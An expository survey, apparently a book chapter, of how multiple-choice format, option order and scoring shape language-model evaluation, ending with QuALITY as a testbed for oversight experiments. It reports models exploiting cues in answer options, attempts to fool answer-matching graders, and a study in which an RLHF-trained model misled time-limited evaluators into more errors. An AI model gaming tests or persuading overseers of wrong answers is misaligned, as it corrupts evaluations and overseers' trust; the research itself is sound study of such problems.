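Suppose a model's recall is 80% when the correct answer is at A, 70% at B, 70% at C and 60% at D. The mean is 70%, and the deviations are 10, 0, 0 and −10 points. Their squares average (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50, so the RStd is the square root of 50, or about 7 points. A model with equal recall at every position has an RStd of zero.

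RStd can mislead if the evaluator uses only one order, because the recall for each position is then calculated from different items. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) examined a sample of 1,140 MMLU items and found 41 whose correct answer was an option such as "all of the above", 37 of them at D. A model that struggles with such items will seem biased against D. Rotating the options removes the problem, since every item then counts once toward the recall for each position.

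Flip rates need a different check, because a model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. Ok and colleagues tested three recent OpenAI models on MMLU and found flip rates of 3.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 11.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 34.2% for GPT-6 Luna. But when they asked Luna the same question twice with the options in the same order, its answers differed 16.8% of the time, compared with 21.0% when the order changed. The two rates were almost the same for the other models, both under 2% for Sol and both between 6% and 7% for Terra. Most of the apparent order sensitivity in these models is therefore ordinary randomness in their answers.

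### Accuracy and stability can diverge

Hanna and Feng tested whether methods that make a model less sensitive to the order of the options also make it more accurate. They used GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions were 20 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and the 1,172 test questions of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

In the simplest strategy, the model replied with a letter. In another, it reasoned briefly before choosing. In two-stage prompting, the model first answered without seeing the options, and a second call matched that answer to one of them. Hanna and Feng also took a majority vote over the four rotations, and tried having the model score the options from 0 to 100, seeing one at a time. The table gives the MMLU results for two of the models and three of the strategies.

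| Model and strategy | Accuracy | Flip rate | RStd (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, letter only | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with reasoning | 89.1% | 13.1% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, two-stage | 81.6% | 12.6% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, letter only | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | 65.6% | 53.3% | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-stage | 59.4% | 49.4% | 8.8 |

Two-stage prompting made GPT-4.1 mini much more stable without making it more accurate. Reasoning made Llama more accurate and nearly equalised its recall across positions, yet more than half of its answers still changed with the order. The two measures of order sensitivity can even move in opposite directions, as they did for Llama under two-stage prompting. (Llama ran on a different hosting route for the two-stage tests, so that comparison is less secure than the others.)

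A stable scoring method can still be inaccurate. In an extreme case, Hanna and Feng hid the options from GPT-4.1 mini and matched its answers to the options with a text-similarity program instead of a second model call. The flip rate was zero because the program ignored the order of the options, but accuracy was 47% because it often failed to recognise correct answers that were worded differently.

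The flip rates may also overstate the benefit of two-stage prompting. Hanna and Feng saved the model's first answer and repeated only the matching step for each rotation, whereas the letter-only strategy required a fresh answer each time. Some of the difference could therefore come from two-stage prompting having fewer chances for random variation. All four models are also small or inexpensive, and stronger models might benefit less from any of these strategies.

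### Effects on rankings

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) studied how much such choices affect a leaderboard. (A harness is the program that puts the questions to a model and scores its output.) Twelve open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the same 3,679 four-option items from MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA under 26 configurations. In 24 of these, which combined four prompt layouts with six orders of the options, the model wrote a letter or digit as its answer. The other two used cloze scoring.

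Gemma 4 31B scored between 31% and 89%, depending on the configuration. It came first in 16 configurations, and Qwen3 14B came first in eight. Qwen won all six configurations that labelled the options with digits, and changing letters to digits in an otherwise matching prompt changed the winner under every order of the options. Two other models won one configuration each, but the margins were one and three items, effectively ties. One of these models, Mixtral 8x7B, ranked 11th of 12 in the reference configuration but was at or near the top under cloze scoring.

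The scoring method had a larger effect than the order of the options. On average, models got 60% of items right under all six orders, 40% under all four layouts, and only 31% under all three scoring methods (letter scoring and two forms of cloze scoring). The scoring figure is the lowest even though three configurations gave answers fewer chances to change. An evaluator who shuffles the options but does not report the scoring method has therefore controlled only the smaller of the two effects.

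Parupudi found that neighbouring models on the leaderboard tied on the items that both answered consistently, and that on average 96% of the gap between them came from items whose result changed with the configuration. But two models can differ on a consistently answered item only if one is right under all 26 configurations and the other is wrong under all 26. This would be rare even for models of clearly different ability, so the ties are weak evidence that the ranking is arbitrary, and the changes of winner between configurations are better evidence.

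The low scores also don't separate ignorance from failure to follow the format. Parupudi's program marked an answer wrong if it found no letter or digit in it. It also converted the text to capitals before looking for a standalone letter, so it could mistake the word "a" in a sentence for option A. A model that answered correctly in a full sentence might therefore get no credit.

### Format effects in safety tests

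Many safety tests are also multiple-choice, although models mostly answer users in free text. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same 220 items in both multiple-choice and free-text form. Some items tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated views. Others came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and from TruthfulQA. Questions about how AI systems work and 50 MMLU questions served as comparisons. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers across all five models.

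| Test | Multiple-choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The models seemed safer when they answered in their own words, but they did worse on MMLU. On sycophancy, the size of the change also depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 42% to 75%, while GPT-5.2 only went from 57% to 60%, so Opus overtook GPT-5.2.

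These differences do not show that the models behaved more safely, because a lenient judge would produce the same pattern. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while another model judged the open ones. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to the whole procedure of asking and scoring. The samples are also small, with 70 sycophancy items and 30 from TruthfulQA. On MMLU, a few open questions still referred to the removed options, which explains part of the drop.

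Gringras argues that format effects matter more in safety tests than in tests of knowledge. If a change of format moves a model from second to fourth place on MMLU, the change may affect only the leaderboard. A safety score, however, can inform a decision about whether to release a model. If a developer required 95% on BBQ, GPT-5.2 (90.0%) and Llama 4 Maverick (94.2%) would fail in the multiple-choice format, but all five models would pass with open answers.

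The format can also change without the evaluator noticing. Gringras tested models inside scaffolds, the software that lets a model work through a task in several steps. One scaffold split each task into parts, sent these to separate model calls and combined the results. It lowered the average safety score across four tests by 7.3 percentage points. The scaffold had mostly left the answer options out of the separate calls, although the final call still included them. When Gringras put the options back on a set of BBQ and TruthfulQA items, four of the five models regained 40% to 91% of the points they had lost. An evaluator who saw only the lower score could easily have concluded that the scaffold made the models less safe.

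### What the remedies repair

Averaging over several orders deals with order effects most directly, but it multiplies the number of model calls. A majority vote over four rotations takes four calls per question, and in Hanna and Feng's MMLU tests it raised accuracy by less than 1 point for three of the models and by about 3 points for Llama. Ok and colleagues tried a version that needs fewer calls, combining each order with its reverse. It removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of items on which the model gave the same wrong answer every time rose by 6.2 points, because many unstable answers had settled on the wrong option.

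Averaging over both orders is also useful when a model acts as the judge in an oversight study. A judge that always picks the first of two answers will be right on every item if the correct answer always comes first. If the experimenter presents each pair in both orders, that judge scores 50%, the same as guessing.

An evaluator can instead estimate how strongly a model prefers each letter and divide that preference out, which needs extra calls on only a small sample of the items. In Ok and colleagues' tests, this cut the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions for the correct answer from 16.7 to 9.6 points, about as much as combining two orders did (8.2 points). But it left the flip rate almost unchanged, because it corrects how the unstable answers are distributed among the letters and does not make the model more certain. The method also requires the letter probabilities,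 and *GYROval* presents reordering as the only workable remedy for hosted models that return only text.

Two-stage prompting takes two calls and keeps the order of the options from influencing the model's first answer. But the second call still has to choose from an ordered list, and hiding the options can make a question harder or impossible to answer. Qwen 2.5 lost almost 6 points on MMLU this way, and on ARC-Challenge its flip rate rose from 14% to 20%. Showing one option at a time removes the order altogether, at the cost of four calls, but a model cannot sensibly judge "all of the above" on its own. On the 78 MMLU items with options of this kind, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with ordinary letter answers. Free-text scoring is simpler than either of these. Wang and colleagues, as *Bits or permutations?* reports, found written answers more robust to reordering than the probabilities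 of the first token when the two disagreed. (The next section compares scoring methods with human grading, and the section on ChatBench looks at how well free-text scores predict results with real users.)

Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to choose between letter and cloze scoring for each item, using examples of which format had worked better for a given model. Compared with the better single format for each model, this raised scores by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but lowered them by 1.2 on MMLU. The gains may be inflated, because the classifier receives the index of the answer along with the question and options. If this means the position of the correct option, the classifier could learn to pick whichever format tends to favour that position. One result suggests that this happened. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model,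 rose from about 53% to 81% on WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%.

A fixed standard requires no extra calls. If every evaluator uses the same program, prompt and scoring method, differences between published scores can no longer come from the setup, as they did in 2023. Stanford CRFM argued for open evaluation programs for this reason. OLMES, a standard proposed by Gu and colleagues, specifies details such as prompt wording and the adjustment for answer length. But a shared configuration can still favour some models, just as the switch from letters to digits favoured Qwen3 14B. Parupudi recommends publishing the range of scores across reasonable configurations along with the headline figure, and naming the scoring method first.

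## Answering without the question or without the options

The model sees the options in both letter scoring and free-text scoring, and they may contain clues that let it pick the correct one without being able to answer the question. Researchers test how often this is possible by showing the model only the options, and measure how much the options help by showing it only the question.

### Producing an answer and recognising one

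Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe the two tasks in terms of sets. Each question Q has a set A_Q that contains every acceptable wording of every correct answer. For the planet item, A_Q includes "Venus", "the second planet from the Sun" and "Venus, at about 243 Earth days". When a model answers freely, the grader has to decide whether its response R belongs to A_Q. A program usually can't do this by looking R up in a list, because there are too many ways to say the same thing.

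In a multiple-choice test, the model receives a question with one correct answer and several incorrect ones, and it gets credit only for choosing the correct answer. This makes grading easy, but the model only has to distinguish the correct answer from the others instead of producing it. The model can use any difference between the options, including differences that have nothing to do with the question. Chandak and colleagues call this a discriminative task, as opposed to a generative one.

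### Choices-only accuracy

To measure such differences, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, to pick the key from the options alone. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples, here sets of options with the key marked. They used a benchmark's own training questions if it had any, and otherwise trained on half of the test questions and tested on the other half. If keys and distractors differed only in whether they answered the question, choices-only accuracy would stay at chance.

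| Benchmark | Options | Choices-only accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA (new version) | 2 | 83% | 66% |

SuperGPQA is a larger benchmark modelled on GPQA and written with help from language models. The questions in MMMU-Pro are about images, which the model did not see either.

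The raw scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro are almost the same, but after correction the shortcut is nearly twice as strong on MMLU-Pro, whose distractors are machine-written. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because MMLU-Pro also has different questions. Still, Chandak and colleagues found the same pattern on an imitation of MMLU for which a model had written all the questions and options, where choices-only accuracy was 61%.

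One possible reason is that machine-written options have a recognisable style. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that distractors from several language models resembled one another but generally did not resemble human-written ones. When an MMLU item grew from four options to ten, the key was always among the original four, so a model that could recognise the six additions would only have to choose among those four. If it then did as well as on MMLU, it would score 39%, close to the measured 41%. This is only a guess about how the fine-tuned model works, and many MMLU-Pro items did not come from MMLU.

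Other cues are easier to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks which cell components bacteria lack. The key lists six components, and every other option lists three. Another question asks for the total entropy change in a particular gas expansion. The key, 0, is the only option without the unit J/K.

Removing the cues is difficult. GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag, the test of passage endings, that was filtered to reduce such problems. Models prompted with only the options did score lower on it than on the original. After fine-tuning, however, choices-only accuracy was 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. Turner and Kurzeja showed that picking the odd one out worked well on TruthfulQA's four-option items, so its makers released a version with one distractor per question. The 83% in the table is for this newer version. Cutting a question down to two options, as many oversight studies do,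 therefore does not remove the problem.

These figures describe the tests and don't show how any particular model earned its score. Chandak and colleagues note that a model given both the question and the options may not use an available shortcut. A model that can already answer the question doesn't need one. Their fine-tuned model had learned the cues from many labelled examples, which models don't ordinarily get when they are tested. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3 4B reached only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, or 14% after correction.

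Chandak and colleagues also describe their figures as a lower bound on the share of items a model can solve without the question, since a better classifier might find more cues. The corrected figures are safer to read as a lower bound, because the raw ones include lucky guesses.

### Answer matching

The simplest way to remove these cues is to hide the options, but free-form answers are then difficult to grade. In answer matching, a second model receives the question, the free-form answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

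Matching an answer to a reference is easier than judging it without one. Judging unaided whether "Venus" is correct requires knowledge of how fast the planets rotate, but a matcher needs no knowledge of planets to detect that "Venus, at about 243 days" agrees with "Venus".

Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Mathematical answers are convenient because a program can reliably grade free answers by checking whether two expressions are equal. The problems also exist in a multiple-choice version. Qwen2.5 7B answered them in several formats, and the researchers compared each method's grades with the program's, question by question.

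Plain percentage agreement would be misleading here. If a model is right 70% of the time, a useless grader that marks everything correct agrees with the truth on 70% of the answers. Scott's π subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

P_o is the observed agreement, and p and q are the shares of answers that the two graders mark correct. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the useless grader, p is 0.7 and q is 1, so P_e is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 and π is −0.18.

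| Method | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option-by-option verification | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 matching | 0.98 |

In option-by-option verification, the model considers each option separately and gets credit only if it accepts the key and rejects every distractor. Overall accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43, so the method often gave credit for the wrong questions.

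Answer matching has a built-in advantage in this comparison because the matcher and the program grade the same response, whereas a multiple-choice test makes the model answer again. A model may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so even flawless grading of the second attempt would not reach a π of 1. But such chance variation should produce errors in both directions, and 85% of the multiple-choice errors gave the model credit for a problem it had got wrong without the options. The options therefore probably account for most of the disagreement.

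For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, no program can check the answers, so two of the researchers graded about 800 responses on each by hand. The best models at matching responses to a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3 4B came close. Models that judged without a reference answer did worse, mostly because they accepted wrong answers. Matching has become this reliable only recently. Llama 2 7B Chat, from July 2023, did at least as well as multiple choice, but Chandak and colleagues consider models of that age too unreliable at matching.

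### Lower scores, changed rankings and lost questions

Chandak and colleagues hid the options on the GPQA Diamond questions that make sense without them. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points, and the best of their 17 models scored about 60%. A benchmark that looks nearly solved as a multiple-choice test may therefore still distinguish between models when they have to write their own answers.

The ranking also changed, with GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moving up and several open-weight models dropping. Chandak and colleagues suggest that developers tune the proprietary models more for conversation. Rankings do not always change, however. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on the same 150 news questions with five options and with none. Scores were higher with the options, but the main findings about which chatbot outperformed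 which held in both formats.

Newer models still depend on the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, 2,576 questions from three medical benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. The advantage of each developer's larger model over its smaller one grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so the multiple-choice format had made the small models look closer to the large ones than they were. But Nananukul and Kejriwal kept every question, so part of the 31-point drop probably comes from questions that have no single clear answer without the options.

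Chandak and colleagues removed questions that could not be answered without their options from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. They used a model's ratings to cut MMLU-Pro from about 12,000 questions to 5,500. Of the 800 they then checked by hand, only 493 were specific enough to answer without options and had a single correct answer. GPQA Diamond shrank from 198 questions to 126. MMLU-Pro's losses were greatest in law, history and psychology, because questions in science and engineering more often have one definite answer. Many questions in these benchmarks evidently break the old item-writing rule that a person who knows the subject should be able to answer with the options covered.

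Answer matching cost about as much to run as multiple choice, and less with a cheap matcher. Matching adds a second model call, but the first response is shorter without options. Models that see options often work out their own answer first and, if it matches none of them, try again or go through the options one at a time.

Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving several answers. Their instructions to the matcher even allow a response to contain extra answers, as long as it covers the reference answer. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) found that simple tricks (padding, vagueness and self-contradiction) generally lowered scores, although one small matcher was unreliable. A model trained to fool a matcher would be a harder test. Answer matching also doesn't suit tasks such as translation or summarising,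 where good answers can differ in content.

### Reasoning models and the options

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to examine the options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tried to measure how much the models gain from this. They ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks, showing the options before the model reasoned, only afterwards, or not at all.

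They define exploitation as the accuracy that a model gains from the options beyond lucky guessing. With A_MC for accuracy when the options come first, A_FT for accuracy without options and k for the number of options, their formula is equivalent to

$$E = A_{MC} - \left[A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right]$$

The part in brackets is the score of a test-taker who knows the answers the model can give without options and guesses blindly on everything else. OpenAI's o3, for example, correctly answered 77.3% of the questions without options. With four options, blind guessing on the rest would raise this to 83.0%. If o3 scored 93% with the options, its exploitation would be 10 points.

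Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when the options came before the reasoning, and the gap tended to be larger for reasoning models. Of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them, only about 23% were explained by the model choosing the option nearest to its wrong answer. The size of the gap is uncertain because a program graded the free answers and could have rejected correct ones written in an unexpected form.

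Raman and colleagues concluded that multiple choice remains a good guide to unaided performance if the model reasons before it sees the options and then picks one without further reasoning. They could test this properly only on models that can answer without reasoning, because most reasoning models start to reason again as soon as the options appear.

They also replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct", which was the right answer in a quarter of four-option items. If the true answer is missing, a model can't find it by comparing the options. Most reasoning models lost between 2 and 15 points, even though they had first worked through the question without options. DeepSeek R1 70B chose the new option on 58% of the items where it was correct and only 6% of the others, which suggests that the loss came mainly from the missing answers and not from the appeal of the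 new option itself.

This measure counts everything a model gains from the options beyond guessing as exploitation, including points gained by sensible elimination. In the planet item, that would include points gained by ruling out Jupiter and Neptune, even though this takes some knowledge of astronomy.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, studied how models choose answers. They tested 12 models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without the question. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone, or 41% after correction for chance. They then read 180 reasoning texts that three models had written for ARC items with the question hidden. Half of these texts led to correct answers.

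They identified five strategies: recalling facts about the options, eliminating false statements, noticing patterns, guessing the question, and using shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. They argue that only the last clearly bypasses what the test is meant to measure. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, for example, the model guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. When models guessed a question on ARC, the guess matched the real question in 83% of cases where they chose correctly and 9% of cases where they chose wrongly. Shallow cues on ARC were more common in failures than in successes.

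A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks for this, including one in which they planted oddities such as duplicate options. The models always mentioned the oddity or changed their answer. The written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but a model that remembers an item could still present its memory as an inference. The same ambiguity arises in a study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, who asked models to rebuild medical questions from the options alone. The best models rebuilt about a quarter of them. Models were also more accurate on the questions they could rebuild, by 7.4 points when shown the options and 14.5 points when not, which could be because they remembered those questions or because those questions were easier.

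The two studies of reasoning models also seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps models answer from the options alone. In Raman and colleagues' tests, the weakest reasoning model did better without the question than the strongest non-reasoning model. Balepur and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy without the question in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but raised accuracy with the question in at least 25. On SuperGPQA, some models scored about the same with and without the question when they did not reason, but did better with the question when they did.

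These results are compatible. Raman and colleagues compared different models, which also differ in training and general ability, while Balepur and colleagues compared the same models with and without reasoning. The second design better isolates the effect of reasoning, and its results suggest that reasoning mostly helps a model use the question.

The remaining disagreement is over what a score is for. If it should predict how well a model answers without a list of options, elimination inflates it, and Raman and colleagues' measure is the right one. They cite an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple choice. If the score should reflect what the model knows, informed elimination is legitimate evidence of partial knowledge. A judge in a two-answer debate is in much the same position as a multiple-choice test-taker, so the judge's task includes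 ruling out an answer for a good reason, but not for being shorter.

Showing the options late does not reveal which kind of elimination took place. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) extended this method to AI agents that search a video for evidence. On LVBench, a long-video test, one agent scored 82.3% when it had the options from the start and 79.2% when it saw them only after the search. Its free answers scored between 53% and 59%, depending on the judge. The options therefore made little difference to the search but added more than 20 points at the final choice. The agent may have found the evidence and worded its free answer badly, or it may have eliminated the wrong options at the end.

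### What this means for writing distractors

A high choices-only score is a reason to inspect a test, but it does not alone show that the distractors are bad. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counts an item as having a shortcut only if models find the correct answer from the options and fail to guess the question. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models were no more accurate on the suspect items than on the rest, which supports the view that models often ignore available shortcuts. The 6% may be too low, because the same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, and a model that remembered a question would seem to have guessed it.

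Adding distractors does not reliably solve the problem. When models were prompted with only the options, Raman and colleagues found MMLU-Pro harder to exploit than MMLU for nearly all ordinary models and many reasoning models. Chandak and colleagues found MMLU-Pro easier to exploit when models were fine-tuned. The extra options apparently make the correct answer harder to guess by common sense but add a pattern that a trained classifier can learn.

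They also bring in new errors. In the BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues estimated that the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct answer from 10% to 22%. One MMLU-Pro item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and a machine-written distractor reads "does not change". (The estimates come from language models that agree only moderately with human reviewers, so they are approximate.)

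Making the options alike in everything except correctness helps more. They should be similar in length, grammar, units and level of detail, and belong to the same category. In one ARC item about exothermic reactions, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the correct answer, the engine, by picking the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle instead.

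The planet item does well by this standard. Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun, Venus the hottest, Jupiter the largest and Neptune the farthest out. Each would be the correct answer to some familiar question, so it is hard to infer the answer from the options alone.

Distractors can also come from real mistakes. Raman and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of several mathematics and programming tests in which the distractors were mostly wrong answers from other models. The tests on which models scored below chance when shown only the options were usually ones that began as free-answer questions and had options added later. Most of the answers on these tests are numbers or short expressions, though, which reveal less about the question than a sentence would.

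A test writer can check whether the options give away the answer by hiding the questions, first from a prompted model and then from one fine-tuned on similar items. Reading the successful attempts helps to distinguish bad distractors from good inferences. An oversight study should also run this check on its judges. If they can find the correct answer in 65% of two-option items with the question hidden, cues in the options will raise their scores under every method of supervision and leave less room to measure a better method's advantage.

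## QuALITY: reading questions under a time limit

QuALITY tests reading comprehension rather than stored knowledge. Each question is about a long story or article supplied with it, so answering takes time but no special training. People who read the whole text nearly always choose the right option, while people who get 45 seconds with it are wrong about half the time. Oversight researchers use this gap to set up experiments in which supervisors cannot check everything a model tells them.

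### Long texts and paid question writers

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains questions written to require an understanding of a whole text. Many earlier tests used passages that a person could read in a few minutes, and in others one short excerpt was often enough to answer a question. The 381 texts in *QuALITY* are about 1,500 to 6,000 words long. Three quarters are stories, mostly science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, an archive of free e-books. The rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction.

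Twenty-two freelance writers, most of whom had studied or worked in literature or teaching, wrote the questions for QuALITY. Two writers worked on each text, and each wrote ten questions with four options. A writer earned $12.50 per text, plus a $1.20 bonus for each question that met three conditions. A majority of the readers with unlimited time had to agree with the writer's answer, a majority of the same group had to rate the question as clear, and a majority of the readers under a strict time limit had to get it wrong. About four questions in ten earned the bonus. The bonus rewarded questions that were hard to answer by skimming, but not trick questions, because careful readers still had to agree on the answer.

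The careful readers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a reading test. Three or five of them read each text and answered all 20 questions, which took 50 to 60 minutes. They also marked ambiguous questions and picked each question's best distractor. Pang and colleagues used the majority choice as the correct answer and dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found unclear, which left 6,737 of 7,620 questions.

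The answer marked correct for a QuALITY question is the one careful readers agreed on, and no reference book can confirm it. In a sample of 500 questions, Pang and colleagues judged that 28% required the reader to interpret the text or its symbolism.

### Speed validation and the HARD subset

Five annotators answered each question in the timed test, which Pang and colleagues call speed validation. Each annotator first read the question and its four options, with no time limit and no access to the text. They then pressed a button to see the text for 40 seconds, which was long enough to skim or search for a keyword but too short to read several thousand words. When the text disappeared, they had 5 more seconds to choose an option. A missing answer counted as wrong.

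One question asks how a woman called Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. A search for "Chevrolet" should find the advertisement quickly. But the correct answer is that she regrets reacting before she had watched all of it, and two of the wrong options describe her as upset or frustrated by what it shows. An annotator who finds only her first reaction could easily choose one of those.

A question belongs to the HARD subset if most of the five timed annotators got it wrong. This applies to 3,360 questions, or 49.9% of the total.

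Timed annotators answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, or 31% after correction for chance. To measure untimed accuracy, Pang and colleagues had three new annotators answer each of 367 questions and took the majority vote. The majority was right on 93.5% of the questions (91% after correction), including 89.1% of the HARD questions and 97.0% of the others. A majority vote is usually more accurate than one person, so this figure is not quite comparable with the timed one. Individual untimed readers agreed with the answer key 91.2% of the time, though their own votes had helped to set it. The time limit therefore seems to lower a reader's accuracy by more than 40 points.

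The low timed scores probably don't reflect a lack of effort. Each batch of ten questions included one that the researchers had written to be answerable in 45 seconds, such as who says a particular line, and annotators got 83.8% of these right.

Some of the 48.2% may come from clues in the questions and options rather than from reading. The best model that Pang and colleagues trained to answer without the text scored 43.3%, so usable clues exist, and an annotator who fails to find the right paragraph can use them too.

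The HARD label is a rough measure of any single question's difficulty. If each timed annotator has an even chance of getting a question right, it will be labeled HARD half the time by luck. The annotators' accuracy also rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned to search better, so a question could more easily be labeled HARD in an early round. HARD questions are still harder on average. Untimed readers did worse on them, and the best model of 2021 scored 46.1% on them compared with 55.4% on the whole test.

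### Time pressure as a stand-in for weak supervision

Pang and colleagues invited the same 45 people to do both the timed and the untimed work. In sandwiching terms, these people were non-experts under the time limit and experts without it. Experts on a QuALITY text need only be good readers with an hour to spare, and they are much cheaper to hire than chemists or lawyers. The next section describes an experiment that gave people five minutes with the story and a chatbot. Some debate studies, covered later, do not let the judge read the story at all.

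The 2021 models scored barely higher than timed readers, so they were of little use in a sandwiching experiment. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) reports that Qwen3 4B, a small recent model, scores 71.1% with the article in view. That is about midway between the scores of timed and untimed readers. Larger models are probably closer to the untimed readers, and some may be too accurate for such an experiment.

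Lack of time is also a problem in supervision. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that AI can produce a literature review or a data analysis within moments, while a researcher who wants to rely on it may have to read the original sources or reproduce the result. This tends to take longer for researchers with less expertise, so the shortages of time and expertise overlap.

Time pressure limits what people can find out, and it may also change how they behave. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as evidence that people under time pressure rely more on outside tools. It relies on this effect to validate a new measure of reliance on AI, which should be higher for programmers with one hour than for those with four. A participant with a short limit may therefore defer to the model more readily than an equally uninformed person who is not in a hurry.

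The analogy with missing expertise is weakest when it comes to the effect of more time. More time raises chance-corrected accuracy on QuALITY from 31% to 91%, but skilled non-experts on GPQA had ample time and still reached only 12%. An employer could solve the QuALITY problem by paying for more hours or organising the work better. The untimed readers spent only about three minutes per question because they could read the text once and answer all 20 questions. Neither more hours nor better organisation would help someone who has read a whole physics paper and doesn't understand it.

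Hurried readers can also make better use of a quotation than laypeople can. If a model quotes a sentence from the story, the reader can confirm that it is there and understand it. A layperson can confirm that a sentence appears in a physics paper, but may not be able to tell whether it supports the model's answer. Supervision methods that rely on pointing to evidence will therefore tend to look better on QuALITY than they would with people who lack expertise.

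Even on QuALITY, a quotation often isn't enough to answer the question. In 81% of their ratings of HARD questions, untimed readers judged that answering required at least a long paragraph or two of the text, and in 26%, that it required a third or more. Pang and colleagues also gave models about 300 words of each text, choosing the sentences most similar to the correct answer. The best model scored 78.3%, 15 points below people who had read the whole text, although some of that gap was due to the models being weak.

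Who selects the passage also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three science articles. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group received the full article, another received three paragraphs chosen by a search program, and a third received an explanation by a language model told to justify the answer. People with the three paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and were about as accurate. People with the explanation were also fast but missed more of the errors. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may still be better for complicated answers.

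Unlike a search program, a model trained to gain approval will look for the quotation that favours its own answer.

### Three minutes with a persuasive model

Wen and colleagues tested their RLHF-trained model on evaluators with a time limit. The model won more approval without becoming more accurate. They hired 45 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had each judge ten practice arguments. They dropped the ten who did worst, especially those who just agreed with the model, so ordinary raters might be easier to mislead than the 35 who remained.

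Each evaluator saw a question, the full text, the correct option and its best distractor, along with the model's choice and argument. Evaluators had three minutes to rate each answer's probability of being correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The study covered 250 questions, with answers from the model before and after RLHF, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

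One of the two reward models was trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other was trained on users' general preferences between chatbot answers.

| Reward model | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on QuALITY arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
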